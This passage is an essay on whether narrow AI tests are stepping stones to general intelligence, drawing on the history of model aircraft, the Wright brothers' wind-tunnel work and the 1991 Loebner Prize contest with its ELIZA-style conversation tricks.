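# Are toy and narrow tests stepping stones to general AI? The paper-airplane analogy and its critics

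## The question and the paper-airplane analogy

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly test their programs on narrow tasks, such as stacking blocks, playing board games, answering short reading questions and chatting with a stranger for a few minutes. Many of them have a much larger goal, general intelligence, which is the ability to handle roughly the range of problems that people handle. Programs have succeeded at many of the narrow tasks, and people have argued for decades about whether these successes bring general intelligence any closer.

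Suppose a program chats by text about the weather for five minutes, and the person at the other end takes it for a human. One observer sees a first step, because the program has shown a little real intelligence and the remaining work is to extend it. Another sees a trick, because the program changed the subject whenever a question went beyond its stock of replies, and ten more minutes would have exposed it. Observers can divide in the same way over a program that wins a simple game on a small board. They may agree about everything the program did and still disagree about what its success leads to.

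People often describe new AI systems publicly as first steps, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell collected examples in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Admirers called Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, the first step of an AI revolution. IBM used nearly the same words for Watson, its quiz-show program, and GPT-3, OpenAI's text-writing program, was called a "step toward general intelligence." Mitchell thinks that people who see a machine do something amazing in one narrow area often assume the whole field has advanced by the same amount, which she considers a fallacy.

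### Paper planes, the Flyer and springs

Both camps often argue from the history of flight. The comparison with paper planes has no known inventor, but a clear version appears in *What To Do*, a thread on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. The thread concerns a blog post of 24 April 2011 in which the mathematical physicist John Baez weighed environmental work against work on making AI safe. The commenters began to dispute how fast an AI could improve itself. One argued that induction, the skill of predicting new observations from old ones, was already clearly the core technical problem of machine intelligence. The commenter compared it to lift, which is central to flight but not the only thing a flying machine needs. People understood the basics of flight before they could fly, the commenter argued, and AI had reached the same point.

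A sceptic in the thread argued that AI was in the reverse position from early aviation. Before people flew, the sceptic said, they had no correct theory of how air moves, but they had a working paper plane and so had performed "the essential engineering feat, in paper." AI had a theory of intelligence but no "paper brain" that thinks. The sceptic credited the paper plane to ancient China; the next section discusses the dates. The reply was that AI needed "more heavy lifting" but did have its paper planes, in the form of forecasters, which predict what comes next in a stream of data, and expert systems, which apply rules of the kind a human specialist would use.

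The sceptic introduced the paper-plane analogy as an argument against AI. Both sides took a paper plane to be a real achievement, but they disagreed about whether AI had an equivalent, that is, whether a forecasting program does a little thinking in the way that a folded sheet of paper does a little flying. Forecasting programs and expert systems appeared together in the thread as candidates. Fifteen years later the two look unequal, because the language models behind today's chatbots forecast text and owe very little to expert systems. The analogy would not have helped a reader at the time choose between them.

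By 2023 the argument had moved on to powered aircraft. In mid-March of that year the computer scientist Scott Aaronson posted a parody on his blog, *On overexcitable children*, in which Wilbur and Orville Wright circle an Ohio cornfield in their Flyer and children from nearby farms run over to gawk. The children's parents dismiss the machine as an amusing toy and talk of carrying passengers across continents as moonshine. They say that it only "seems-to-fly" and that it sidesteps the true mystery of how birds fly. They also object that balloons have been around for a century, that the brothers keep their design secret, and that only the rich will benefit. Aaronson, who was working at OpenAI at the time, was aiming at critics of GPT-4, the company's new language model, and he told a reader that the linguist Noam Chomsky and his allies had driven him to satire.

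The same reader had objected that the parody mixed complaints about secrecy with denials that the technology mattered. The objection is fair, because whether the Wrights should publish their drawings, or who will profit from them, has no bearing on whether the Flyer leads to the airliner. The parents also say that the machine is a toy, that it only imitates flight, and that it is a scientific dead end, and these remarks are relevant to that question.

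The computer scientist Stuart Shieber makes the opposing comparison in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. He imagines a yearly prize for human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day, won first by a man with big springs on his shoes and then by people with bigger springs.

### Terms

A *toy test* is a test in a deliberately simplified setting, such as a table of blocks or a small grid game. Its designer has removed most of what makes the world hard to deal with, such as poor visibility, unfamiliar objects or unstated goals. A *narrow test* covers one kind of task, which may be very hard, as chess is. Many toy tests are also narrow. The worry about toy tests is that success will not carry over to a messier setting, while the worry about narrow tests is that success in one kind of task is little evidence of ability in any other.

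A *shortcut* is a way to score well on a test without the ability that its designers wanted to detect. Shieber was criticising a 1991 contest in which judges tried to tell programs from people by typed conversation. He complained that its rules rewarded tricks such as dodging questions and inserting random typing errors. Whether a method is a shortcut depends on what the designers wanted. Springs, for example, are a good way to win a contest for the highest jump, but they are a shortcut if the organisers wanted flight and measured height.

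A researcher can arrive at a shortcut without meaning to cheat. George (2019), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, reproduced a comic strip about a flight researcher who takes no interest in birds, writes down an objective function for flight (a formula that scores each design) and ends up with a catapult. The researcher is sincere, but a catapult does put things in the air, and a better catapult scores higher if the formula rewards distance or height. George advised looking closely at how catapult flight differs from bird flight, and comparing the successes of deep learning (the method of training large artificial neural networks) with human intelligence in the same way.

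*Transfer* is the use of something learned or built for one task in a different task. People who argue about AI often have only one of its two kinds in mind. In the first, the program can handle the new task, as a person who knows one card game quickly picks up another. In the second, the program is useless outside its own task, but its builders reuse the technique. For example, a chess program that cannot play draughts may still contain a search procedure, a way of looking ahead through possible moves, that works for draughts once someone adds the rules of that game.

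### Three senses of "stepping stone"

A stepping stone is a result that helps reach a larger goal. A result can help in at least three ways, and much of the disagreement over paper planes and springs comes from failing to distinguish them.

A narrow test can serve as evidence that general AI is nearer than people had thought. Aaronson added an example to the top of his parody a few days after posting it. The economist Bryan Caplan had given his midterm exam to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which earned a D, and Caplan then bet that no AI would get A's on his exams before 2029. Three months later GPT-4 earned an A on the same exam. Its training data ended before Caplan made the exam public, which rules out memorising the answers, the most obvious shortcut. An A in economics is a long way from general intelligence, but the speed of the change was a reason to revise forecasts, and Caplan admitted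 he had been wrong and revised his. However, nobody learned any method for building AI from the exam.

Evidence of this kind is easy to misread, because a program can be close to a perfect score on a test and still be far from the goal. The LessWrong commenter who put induction at the centre gave the example of the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress one particular file as tightly as possible, which requires predicting text well. The commenter estimated that a perfect compressor would beat the reigning champion by only about 25 percent, but attributed part of this closeness to the choice of file and expected the same programs to look much further from perfect on more challenging material.

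A result can also supply a *method* that the larger goal needs. Suppose two teams enter programs in a small grid game. One team works out the best move for every position by hand and stores the moves in a table, and its program never loses. The other team writes a learning procedure that contains no facts about the grid and lets it practise, and its program loses one game in three. The table is useless for anything else, but the learning procedure might work on a larger game or on a task that is not a game. If it does, the second program was the better stepping stone, even though its score gave almost no evidence of this at the time.

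The remaining sense is *incentive*, meaning that a result, or a prize for one, can draw effort to the right work. Shieber's example of success is the Kremer Prize, which the industrialist Henry Kremer set up in 1959 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure-eight course. By Shieber's account, nobody was actively building such aircraft when the prize began. By the time the *Gossamer Condor* won it in 1977, its makers were competing with several other teams whose planes already flew substantial distances. The prize worked well as an incentive, and winning it required no new basic science because the aerodynamics and physiology were well understood by 1959. One expert had already said that people could fly under their own power if someone offered a prize.

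Incentives can also pull the wrong way, which is the main point of the springs story. The contestants know that springs aren't wings, but they build springs because the next contest is a year off and they have no time to study wings. Hugh Loebner, who founded the contest that Shieber was attacking, answered in *why a loebner prize* that a dependable yearly award would give people time for long-term goals, and that primitive early winners would tempt others to enter. He added that a serious effort to fly with springs might have produced better springs for coaches, to the benefit of Mozart, who complained in 1781 that the mail coach had hurt his backside. This is a fair point about transfer, but it doesn't answer whether springs are a stepping stone to flight, because research that is useful elsewhere can still be a detour from the goal that people claimed for it.

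### What the analogy can do

One of Aaronson's readers, Raoul Ohio, remarked that people had used this exact analogy millions of times for wild ideas, most of them stupid. The objection is serious because failed inventions also start out small, clumsy and mocked, so resembling the Flyer at that stage does little to separate good ideas from bad ones. Aaronson replied, without defending the analogy, that the idea was no longer wild because the actual airplane was now flying around the actual cornfield. Any force the parody has therefore comes from what GPT-4 could do, and a reader who doubted GPT-4's abilities had no reason to be persuaded by the comparison to the Wrights.

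The comparison can also support almost any opinion. Under the same post, one reader thought that current AI resembled the failed aircraft before the Wrights, and that someone still had to work out the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift. Another admired airplanes but doubted that anybody could scale up a Boeing until it did what an eagle does. A third pointed out that the enthusiasts had been wrong too, citing Ford's work, begun in 1925, on a small plane for everyone. Aaronson answered that the obstacles to personal flying machines were more social and economic than technical. The readers more or less agreed on the history of flight but disagreed about where AI stood in it.

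A paper plane has no engine, pilot or cargo, but it shares what matters with an airliner, which is that air pushing on its wings keeps it up. A jumper on springs may get higher than the paper plane, but nothing holds him up once he leaves the ground, and stronger springs only make the hop longer. Ranking the two by height, the obvious thing to measure, can therefore put the wrong one first. For AI, the analogy suggests asking what produced a test score, whether it would keep working in a larger and less tidy setting, and whether a program could have reached the same score another way. Experiments can answer these questions, at least in part.

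The analogy is weaker when applied to the goals of the two fields. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a call for closer ties between AI and neuroscience, notes that aeronautical engineers do not aim at bird-level flight, whereas human-level intelligence is a major goal of AI. An airplane can be a complete success without being able to perch on a branch, but a program whose range of abilities falls well short of people's has not met that goal, however useful it is. Someone who only wants useful machines can therefore accept the comparison with aircraft more readily than someone who wants general AI.

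The larger difficulty is that AI has no agreed counterpart to lift. Anyone with a modern textbook can say that a paper plane has lift and springs do not, but early aircraft designers had no such textbook. *Position* (2026), a paper on how AI researchers should study the training of their models, notes that those designers adjusted wing shapes and control surfaces by trial and error, and that flight became a predictable engineering discipline only with modern aerodynamics. Induction is one proposal for AI's counterpart to lift, but it is contested. Aaronson told one of his readers that if an AI comes to understand something, it will be because its builders gave it a general rule for learning and a vast number of examples, not because they knew what understanding is. If he is right, builders can make a working system first and find the theory later, roughly as the Wrights did. Until they find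 it, outside observers have no sure way to tell work that leads toward general AI from work that only looks promising.

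## Model aircraft and toys before powered flight

The sceptic in the LessWrong thread relied on the claim that people in ancient China flew paper planes about two thousand years before the airplane. If they did, a miniature version of flight worked long before anyone had a correct theory of how air moves. That date is very probably wrong, and so is the common correction that nobody made a paper plane until after the Wright brothers had flown.

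### When paper planes first appeared

Many popular accounts trace paper planes to China. Roughly Daily's *The most important things are paper airplanes and dreams* credits Chinese engineers with making the earliest ones around 2,000 years ago, but these are craft of bamboo and paper or linen that look more like kites. Unlike a paper plane, which glides freely, a kite stays up because a string holds it against the wind. The Public Paperfolding History Project's *Paper Planes*, a catalogue of dated written evidence, reports finding nothing to support a Chinese origin and suggests that people may have confused planes with kites.

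Burke says the opposite in *Paper Into Planes*, that people began making paper airplanes only several years after the Wrights' flights of 1903, because until then nobody knew what an airplane looked like. The Museum of Play mentions a "purported invention, in 1909" but notes that historians disagree. A late date is hard to reconcile with Smithsonian magazine's *Paper Airplanes Flew Decades Before Real Ones Did*, which describes folding instructions in *Every Little Boy's Book* of 1864 for a "paper dart" that any modern child would call a paper airplane. The Public Paperfolding History Project's *The Paper Dart / The Paper Arrow* lists instructions from 1859 and mentions in print from 1786, when a magazine story had boys sticking paper darts in a schoolmaster's wig. The earliest mentions have no pictures, so the fold is uncertain. The compiler infers that boys threw these darts by hand, partly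 from an 1828 anecdote that describes holding them between the forefingers.

The right date therefore depends on what counts as a paper plane. Folded sheets that glide from the hand certainly existed by 1859 and probably by 1786. Folded sheets that their makers thought of as flying machines mostly came later. The catalogue's first "Paper Aeroplane" is from an American children's magazine of 1886, and according to Smithsonian magazine, "plane" did not fully replace "dart" until the 1950s and 60s. In at least one earlier case, Butler and Edwards took out a British patent in 1867 for a steam-powered aeroplane that looks very like a paper dart. The Public Paperfolding History Project found that the patent lapsed in 1870 because nobody paid the stamp duty.

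The sceptic's argument still holds if paper planes preceded powered flight by about a century rather than two thousand years. But for most of that century, people had a working glider and treated it as a toy. This is a problem for both sides of the argument about AI. If people could fail to recognise the significance of a paper plane, they could also fail to recognise a "paper brain", so the fact that nobody can point to one proves little. Yet owning a paper plane did not bring anybody noticeably closer to flying. The devices that did had builders who measured something, or changed something and tried again.

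### Cayley and Pénaud

George Cayley, an English baronet, began his work on flight in 1796 with a toy. He stuck four feathers into each of two corks, joined the corks with a shaft and a whalebone bow, and wound up the bow's string, and the toy rose to the ceiling. Cayley wrote in *On Aerial Navigation* that anyone could make one in ten minutes. In 1804 he flew what the Science Museum Group's *George Cayley* calls the first successful glider model on record. It was about five feet long, with a kite for a wing, a tail on a universal joint and a movable weight for adjusting the balance, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Sir George Cayley*. Earlier designers had copied birds and expected flapping wings to both hold the machine up and drive it forward. Cayley gave the two jobs to different parts, so he could study support and balance on a glider even though no suitable engine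 existed.

Cayley also repeated his tests at larger sizes. By 1810, when he published the second part of *On Aerial Navigation*, he had built a machine with 300 square feet of wing. When a person ran forward in it against a light breeze, it often lifted him and carried him several yards. In 1853 a full-size glider carried Cayley's coachman 900 feet across a valley. But Cayley also listed obstacles that grow with size. One was that a large machine would beat its wings slowly and sink between strokes, whereas a small bird beats its wings so quickly that it is still rising from one stroke when the next begins.

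Cayley was less careful with a report from Vienna that a watchmaker, Jacob Degen, had raised himself off the ground with wings. He called this sufficient proof that a man could fly like a bird. The published reports had left out a balloon that carried most of Degen's weight. The ascent was almost worthless as evidence about winged flight, but news of it prompted Cayley to publish the principles of the fixed-wing aircraft.

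In August 1871 the Frenchman Alphonse Pénaud showed the next important model to members of a Paris flying society. It weighed 0.56 ounces, about a third of which was the twisted rubber that drove its propeller. The engineer Octave Chanute, in *Aeroplanes* (1892), recorded a flight of 131 feet in 11 seconds. More importantly, the model kept itself level without anyone steering. Pénaud had placed its weight slightly ahead of the middle of the wing, so the nose tended to drop, and had fixed a small tail behind, tilted about eight degrees downward relative to the wing. When the model dived, it gained speed and the air pressed harder on the top of the tail, pushing the tail down and the nose up. When it climbed, it lost speed, the pressure on the tail eased, and the weight in front brought the nose down again. Chanute remarked that the fold at the back of a paper aeroplane works on the same principle.

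Pénaud later designed a 2,640-pound machine to carry two men, but nobody would pay for it, and he died in 1880 before he was thirty. Chanute doubted that it would have worked. The toy's tail only had to keep it level, but a steersman would also move the large machine's tail to climb or descend. Each change of angle would shift the point where the air pressed on the wing, and there was no practical way to shift the machine's weight to match, so it might have pitched or plunged. Other French experimenters thought the tail would act too slowly on a large craft to prevent a disaster. Flying the toy could not settle either question, because it had no steersman and recovered its balance within a few feet.

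### What changes when a model grows

In 1878, when Orville and Wilbur Wright were boys, their father brought home a toy helicopter made of cork, bamboo and paper, with two screws that rubber bands turned in opposite directions. The brothers recalled in *The Early History of the Airplane* that they later built larger and larger copies. They were astonished to find that the larger the copy was, the less it flew, and they gave up and went back to kites.

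Suppose someone builds a copy of a model airplane that is four times as large in every dimension, using the same materials. The copy has 16 times the wing area, but it weighs 64 times as much because its weight depends on volume. Each square foot of wing must therefore carry four times the load. The lift from a given wing at a given angle rises with the square of the speed, so the copy has to fly at least twice as fast as the model to stay up.

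| Quantity | Large copy compared with model |
|---|---|
| Length, wingspan | 4 times |
| Wing area | 16 times |
| Weight | 64 times |
| Load per square foot of wing | 4 times |
| Minimum flying speed | 2 times |
| Power needed to stay up | about 128 times |
| Stress in the wing's main beams | about 4 times |

The power figure assumes that the air's resistance remains the same fraction of the weight. The engine must then overcome 64 times the resistance at twice the speed, so it has to deliver twice as much power for each pound of aircraft. The same reasoning explains the boys' failure. As adults, the Wrights wrote that a machine of twice the dimensions needs eight times the power, but this calculation gives about eleven times. The stress figure follows because a beam four times as thick in both directions has 16 times the cross-section to carry 64 times the load.

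Pénaud's two machines fit the rule for speed surprisingly well. His toy had about 15 square feet of wing per pound and his full-size design had 0.24, so each square foot of the larger wing would carry roughly 60 times as much weight. Speed rises with the square root of that load, so the full-size machine should fly a little under eight times as fast as the toy. The toy flew at about 12 feet per second, which gives around 65 miles an hour for the large machine. Pénaud's design speed was 60, so he evidently understood that it would have to fly much faster than the toy. Someone who had seen only the toy fly could not have known that, or guessed how much harder the large machine would be to land.

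### Langley's models and the Great Aerodrome

Samuel Langley, an astronomer and the head of the Smithsonian Institution, made the best-known attempt to move from a model to a piloted aircraft. On 6 May 1896, a catapult on a houseboat in the Potomac River launched his Aerodrome No. 5, a 25-pound steam-powered craft 13 feet long. It flew 3,300 feet in about 90 seconds, climbing in a spiral until the steam ran out, then settled gently on the water, according to Air & Space magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*. A second flight that day covered 2,300 feet, and another model flew nearly 4,700 feet in November, according to the Linda Hall Library. Nobody had flown an engine-driven machine of that size before. *Letter to the Editor* quotes Langley as writing afterwards that he had finished the part of the work that seemed specially his, "the demonstration of the practicability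 of mechanical flight".

Langley then built the Great Aerodrome with $50,000 from the War Department. It was 52 feet long and weighed 750 pounds with its pilot, Charles Manly. A gasoline-powered model a quarter of its size flew on 8 August 1903. The full-size machine fell into the river after catapult launches on 7 October and 8 December, the second of them nine days before the Wrights flew.

People have argued ever since about the cause. Langley said the aircraft was sound and that the launcher had caught it both times. This was plausible, because another of his models had crashed at launch on the afternoon of the 1896 success when a wire snagged on its support, as *Mechanical Flight* recounts. But the only photograph of the December attempt shows the rear wings folded up. *Rebuilding a Reputation* takes this to mean that their main beams snapped at the root when the wings took the full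 weight, and finds that the wings failed or bent out of shape in October too. Both explanations may be right, since a snag would break a weak frame more easily than a strong one. Linda Hall Library's *Flying Machines* describes how Langley's successor at the Smithsonian had the machine rebuilt in 1914 to test the launcher theory. It made some short hops from a lake, but the rebuilders had altered and strengthened so much of it that the hops proved nothing about the 1903 original.

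Peter Jakab, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, told Air & Space magazine that the Great Aerodrome failed because Langley simply scaled up his smaller models, and a structure that held together at 13 feet could not hold together at four times that length. But the Great Aerodrome was not an exact enlargement. It was four times as long as No. 5 but only 30 times as heavy, according to Langley's own figures, while an exact copy would have been 64 times as heavy. Langley kept the load on the wings down by building very lightly, which left less material to resist the forces of launch and flight.

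A stronger frame would not have solved the problem of control. Jakab notes that the tail moved only up and down and that the rudder sat in the middle of the body, where it had little effect. Neither fault had mattered in 1896, because No. 5 carried no pilot and did not have to follow a set course. It flew along a curve determined by its fixed surfaces until it ran out of steam. An unmanned model cannot test whether a pilot can control the aircraft, however far it flies, so Manly would have had to find out during his first flight.

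The 1896 flights were evidence that an engine could keep a heavy machine in the air. They also encouraged work on flight. Jakab says that few people took flight seriously as a career in the 1890s and that the interest of a scientist of Langley's standing gave the subject credibility. The flights were much less useful as a source of method, and Jakab judges that No. 5 "wasn't a working prototype for any real flying machine".

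### Learning to balance

The Wrights thought Langley had attacked the problem in the wrong order. They disliked what they called the "wasteful extravagance" of mounting costly machinery on wings that no one knew how to manage. They preferred the approach of Otto Lilienthal, a German who glided down hills under wings of his own design until a crash killed him in 1896. The brothers worked out that in five years he had spent only about five hours in the air, mostly in glides of around ten seconds. They said nobody would let a cyclist ride through a crowded city with so little practice, and they were impressed that he had managed so well.

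The Wrights admired Lilienthal's results but rejected his way of steering. Lilienthal kept his balance by swinging his body. A man's weight is fixed and he can move it only so far, while the forces that upset a glider grow with the area of its wings and the speed of the wind, so a method that worked on a small glider was bound to fail on a large machine. The Wrights instead twisted the wings, so that one side met the wind at a steeper angle than the other and the wind pushed the craft level. A bigger wing or a stronger wind would then increase the correction along with the disturbance.

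Before they had built anything large, the brothers judged a successful small-scale method by asking how it would behave at a larger size. They still tested their own idea in stages. In 1900 they flew a glider as a kite with nobody on it, working the controls by cords from the ground. They were pleased with the results, but added that such a test is never wholly convincing until actual gliding confirms it. They managed about two minutes of gliding in total that year.

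### The lift equation and the wind tunnel

The glider of 1901 was much larger, and it produced about a third of the lift that the brothers had calculated. They had used the standard formula, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story* sets out:

L = k × S × V² × C

L is the lift in pounds, S the wing area in square feet and V the speed of the air in miles per hour. k is the pressure of a one-mile-an-hour wind on one square foot of flat plate held perpendicular to the wind. C, the lift coefficient, is the ratio of a wing's lift to the force of the same wind on such a plate of equal area, and it depends on the wing's shape and angle. The brothers used the accepted value of .005 for k and took C from Lilienthal's published tables.

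*Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), Wilbur Wright's talk to engineers in Chicago that September, gives enough figures to redo the calculation. With 308 square feet of wing, a 17-mile-an-hour wind and Lilienthal's value of .545 for an angle of three degrees, the formula predicts 243 pounds of lift, slightly more than the 240 pounds that the glider and its operator weighed. In fact, at that wind and angle the wings would not hold up even the 100-pound glider without its operator.

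Both k and C were under suspicion. The engineer John Smeaton published a paper on windmills in 1759, and other people later derived the value .005 for k from it and named it after him, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Smeaton's Coefficient*. Better values had been available for years. Cayley's result, published in 1809 and obtained by whirling a one-foot-square flat surface on a long arm, comes to about .0039 in the Wrights' units. Langley and the Weather Bureau had both found about .0032, as Wright pointed out in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*. In his letter *Chicago, October 12, 1901*, Chanute listed values from .0033 to .00492 and noted that the high ones came from tests in natural wind and the low ones from whirling machines. By then Wilbur had traced much of the error to .005 and preferred .0033, as he told Chanute in *Dayton, October 6, 1901*. The modern value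 is .00326, according to NASA.

Correcting this one number closes only about half of the gap, because the formula still predicts 158 pounds with the modern value, although popular accounts often blame the number for the whole failure. Wilbur also blamed a wind gauge that read almost 15 percent too high, the loss of lift when one wing sits above another, and Lilienthal's figure for that shallow angle. Lilienthal's tables as a whole turned out to be largely correct, as *Kitty Hawk in a Box* describes.

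The brothers needed a way to measure C without knowing k. They first mounted a small curved surface and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel so that the two forces would cancel if the accepted figures were right. The wheel turned, which showed that the figures were wrong but not by how much. So they built a wind tunnel, a long box with a fan at one end, and put a balance made from hacksaw blades and wire inside it.

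The balance set a miniature wing against flat plates in the same stream of air. The wing's lift swung a pair of arms to one side while the pressure on the plates pushed them back, and a pointer came to rest at the angle, a, where the two forces were equal. The lift of the wing is k × S × V² × C. The opposing force from plates of area A is k × A × V² × sin a. Because k and V² appear in both, they cancel, which leaves

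C = (A ÷ S) × sin a

If the plates and the wing have the same area, the lift coefficient, C, is the sine of the angle on the dial. NASA's *lift balance operation* explains that this separated the two suspected errors. The brothers could measure C in the tunnel and then calculate k from their records of the full-size gliders. A second balance measured the ratio of lift to drag, the air's backward pull on the wing.

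Between September and December 1901, the Wright brothers tested wings that differed in one feature at a time, and they tabulated nearly 50 shapes at angles from zero to 45 degrees. Some results were so strange that they doubted the apparatus. The pressure on a flat square seemed to be greater at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, which contradicted all earlier experimenters. To check this, they made a weather vane with two flat plates set at 80 degrees to each other. If the result was right, any small swing would increase the pressure on the plate that pushed the vane further round, so the vane would not stay pointed straight into the wind, and this is what they observed.

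### What a model preserves

A wing small enough to fit in a box has a tiny fraction of a glider's lift and weight. The tunnel was useful because it measured a ratio that depends mainly on the wing's shape and angle, so it stays roughly constant as the wing grows. It isn't exactly constant because air is slightly sticky, which matters more to a small, slow wing. Engineers express this effect with the Reynolds number, which is the speed of the air times the depth of the wing from front to back, divided by the ratio of the air's viscosity (its stickiness) to its density. The Reynolds number was about 25,000 for Pénaud's toy and about 1.5 million for the Wrights' 1901 glider at 24 miles an hour.

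At ordinary flying speeds, two wings with the same shape, angle and Reynolds number have the same pattern of airflow and so the same lift coefficient. When their Reynolds numbers are far apart, the patterns can differ. At low Reynolds numbers the air tends to break away from the wing sooner, which affects thin wings less than thick ones, so the best shape in a small wind tunnel may not be the best shape for a large aircraft. Matching the Reynolds number is difficult because a quarter-size model in ordinary air would need wind at four times the speed of the full-size aircraft.

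A model is informative only about the quantities it preserves, and no model preserves them all. Pénaud's toy preserved the arrangement of weight, wing and tail that makes an aircraft level itself, but not the load on the wing, the flying speed or the stress on the frame, and it had no pilot. Langley's No. 5 had much the same gaps. The Wrights' tunnel preserved only the shape of the wing and its angle to the air, but those were what the brothers wanted to know about, and they checked the answers at full size. A flight engineer can list most of the relevant quantities and say which ones a given model preserves, but a researcher who tests a program on a simplified task has no such list, so it is much harder to predict what will carry over.

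According to Benson, who writes for NASA, the brothers used the tunnel data to shape the wings of their 1902 glider, which overcame the shortage of lift. They also fixed a problem that had appeared only in free flight and that no wind tunnel test of a stationary wing could have shown. When they twisted the wings, the side at the steeper angle was supposed to rise, but it also met more resistance, slowed down and sometimes sank. A fixed upright fin at the back made this worse, so they replaced it with a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting, which cured the problem.

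The brothers also used the tables to design propellers, a purpose they had not made them for. A propeller is in effect a wing that travels in a spiral, so they could use the same data once they had worked out the theory, which took months of argument. They had hoped to borrow the theory from shipbuilders, but after a century of using screw propellers, shipbuilders had only rules of thumb. The Wrights' first propellers converted 66 percent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Langley or the inventor Hiram Maxim had managed.

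On 17 December 1903 the Wrights' powered machine made four flights, the first lasting 12 seconds and the longest covering 852 feet in 59 seconds. Langley's model had flown almost four times as far in 1896. Ranking the two designs by distance would have favored the wrong one, because distance does not measure most of what separated them, such as whether a pilot could bring the nose down or level the wings after a gust.

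Wilbur Wright argued in his 1901 lecture that flight was poorly suited to gradual progress. A steamboat that makes 40 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower will still make four with one horsepower, so shipbuilders could start with weak engines and improve them. A flying machine that makes 50 miles an hour with the same 1,000 horsepower cannot stay up on less than about half that power. He said people had solved travel by land and water in the nineteenth century because they could "begin with small achievements", while flight had to wait. He seems right about powered flight but too pessimistic about the problem as a whole, because the brothers found small achievements to begin with by using gravity and wind in place of an engine. In the autumn of 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides, some in winds of 36 miles an hour, with a full-size wing and a man at the controls.

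Even the Wright brothers' flights of 1903 did not test turning, because they were all roughly straight. When the brothers began to fly in circles in 1904, the machine sometimes tipped sideways and the pilot could not right it, although he could have done so at once in straight flight. They did not fully fix the problem until the end of September 1905.

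## The Loebner Prize and the argument about short chats

A short chat on a well-chosen subject can hide a program's weaknesses, much as straight flights hid the Wrights' trouble with turns. The Loebner Prize, the contest Shieber attacked, produced many years of short chats, and its founder and critics drew opposite conclusions from them.

### Turing's test and the restricted version

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, on any subject and in any style, and tries to work out which is which. If judges do no better than guessing, the computer passes the game, now called the *Turing test*. Shieber explains the reasoning in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. People show their intelligence in how they converse, so a machine whose conversation is indistinguishable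 from a person's must count as intelligent too. Failing the test doesn't prove that a machine lacks intelligence, because an intelligent machine might not talk like a person.

The reasoning holds only if the judge can ask anything. Turing chose conversation because it can cover almost any field of human activity, so a program prepared for only a few subjects should do poorly.

In the same paper, Turing made a forecast that people often mistake for the test. He expected that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of picking out the machine after five minutes of questioning. A program that fools three judges in ten for five minutes fulfils the forecast but does not pass the test, because the judges are still right much more often than chance.

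Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer with a doctorate in sociology, wanted somebody to run the Turing test. He promised $100,000 to the maker of the first program to pass it in full, and he insisted on a contest every year that would always award a small prize to the best program entered. A committee that included the philosophers Daniel Dennett and W. V. Quine and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum spent almost two years planning the first contest.

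The committee knew that no program had any chance in Turing's version, so it added two rules. Each program or person would have a single topic, and the judges had to stay on it. The judges also had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". A Turing test that limits the topic, style of questioning or time is called a *restricted Turing test*.

### The contest of 8 November 1991

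The Computer Museum in Boston hosted the contest. It received more than 130 requests for application materials, and six programs competed. The organisers found ten judges through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little beyond typing ability, and they deliberately chose people without computing expertise. Four other people, called confederates, were to sit at hidden terminals as the programs' human rivals. But the rented computers failed, and after almost two hours of repairs the contest began with only two confederates. The organisers also cut each chat from about fifteen minutes to about seven to suit the reporters' deadlines.

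The programs' topics were burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk, whimsical conversation, unhappy relationships and second-grade school subjects. The confederates talked about Shakespeare and women's clothing. Each judge ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were computers and those they thought were people.

Ten judges gave 60 verdicts on the six programs, and eight were wrong. Five of the errors were about Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was whimsical conversation and which won the $1,500 prize. Two judges mistook the relationships program for a person, one mistook a program imitating a seven-year-old for a person, and the other three programs fooled nobody. By Shieber's count, three judges also mistook Cynthia Clay, the confederate who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one because they thought no human would know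 so much. On that count, the judges were about as likely to misidentify a person as a program.

The breakdown may have caused some of the errors. The organisers had told the judges that at least two of their partners were human, and after it exactly two were. A judge who mistook one of them for a computer had to call a program human to reach two. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced only two of the mistakes.

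Half the judges took Weintraub's program for a person after about seven minutes. Turing had predicted that a program would fool three in ten after five minutes, so by the numbers alone, Weintraub's program fulfilled the forecast nine years early. But people who knew about computers could easily tell all six programs from the human confederates.

### How the programs kept talking

Most of the techniques went back to ELIZA, a program that Weizenbaum wrote at MIT between 1964 and 1966. In its best-known form, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist who encourages patients by reflecting their statements back to them. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997) reproduces a sample conversation in which a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, and ELIZA printed "Your boyfriend made you come here". When she typed that her mother took care of her, ELIZA printed a question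 about who else in her family did.

A program like this needs no representation of what the words mean. It searches the typed sentence for words on a list and, if it finds one, prints a reply that its author wrote for that word. It can also copy part of the sentence, swap the pronouns so that "my" becomes "your", and insert it into a prewritten question. If nothing matches, it prints a line that suits almost any occasion, such as a request to hear more.

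An exchange in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* shows Weintraub's program doing the same. One judge said it had been a long day, the weather was unpleasant and it was time for some fun, then asked for a joke to lift the clouds. The program answered, "Everybody talks about the weather but nobody seems to do much about it." Shieber thinks the word "weather" or "clouds" triggered this line. The program then printed "Why do you need to tell me", repeated the judge's remark about being ready for fun with "I" changed to "you", and finished with a long groan. The program never had to work out that the judge had asked for a joke, though a friendly reader can find some dry teasing in its replies.

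The method fails on ordinary sentences. When the same judge complained that the program was being difficult and added "aren't you?", the program repeated the complaint with the pronouns swapped, ending with "aren't i?"

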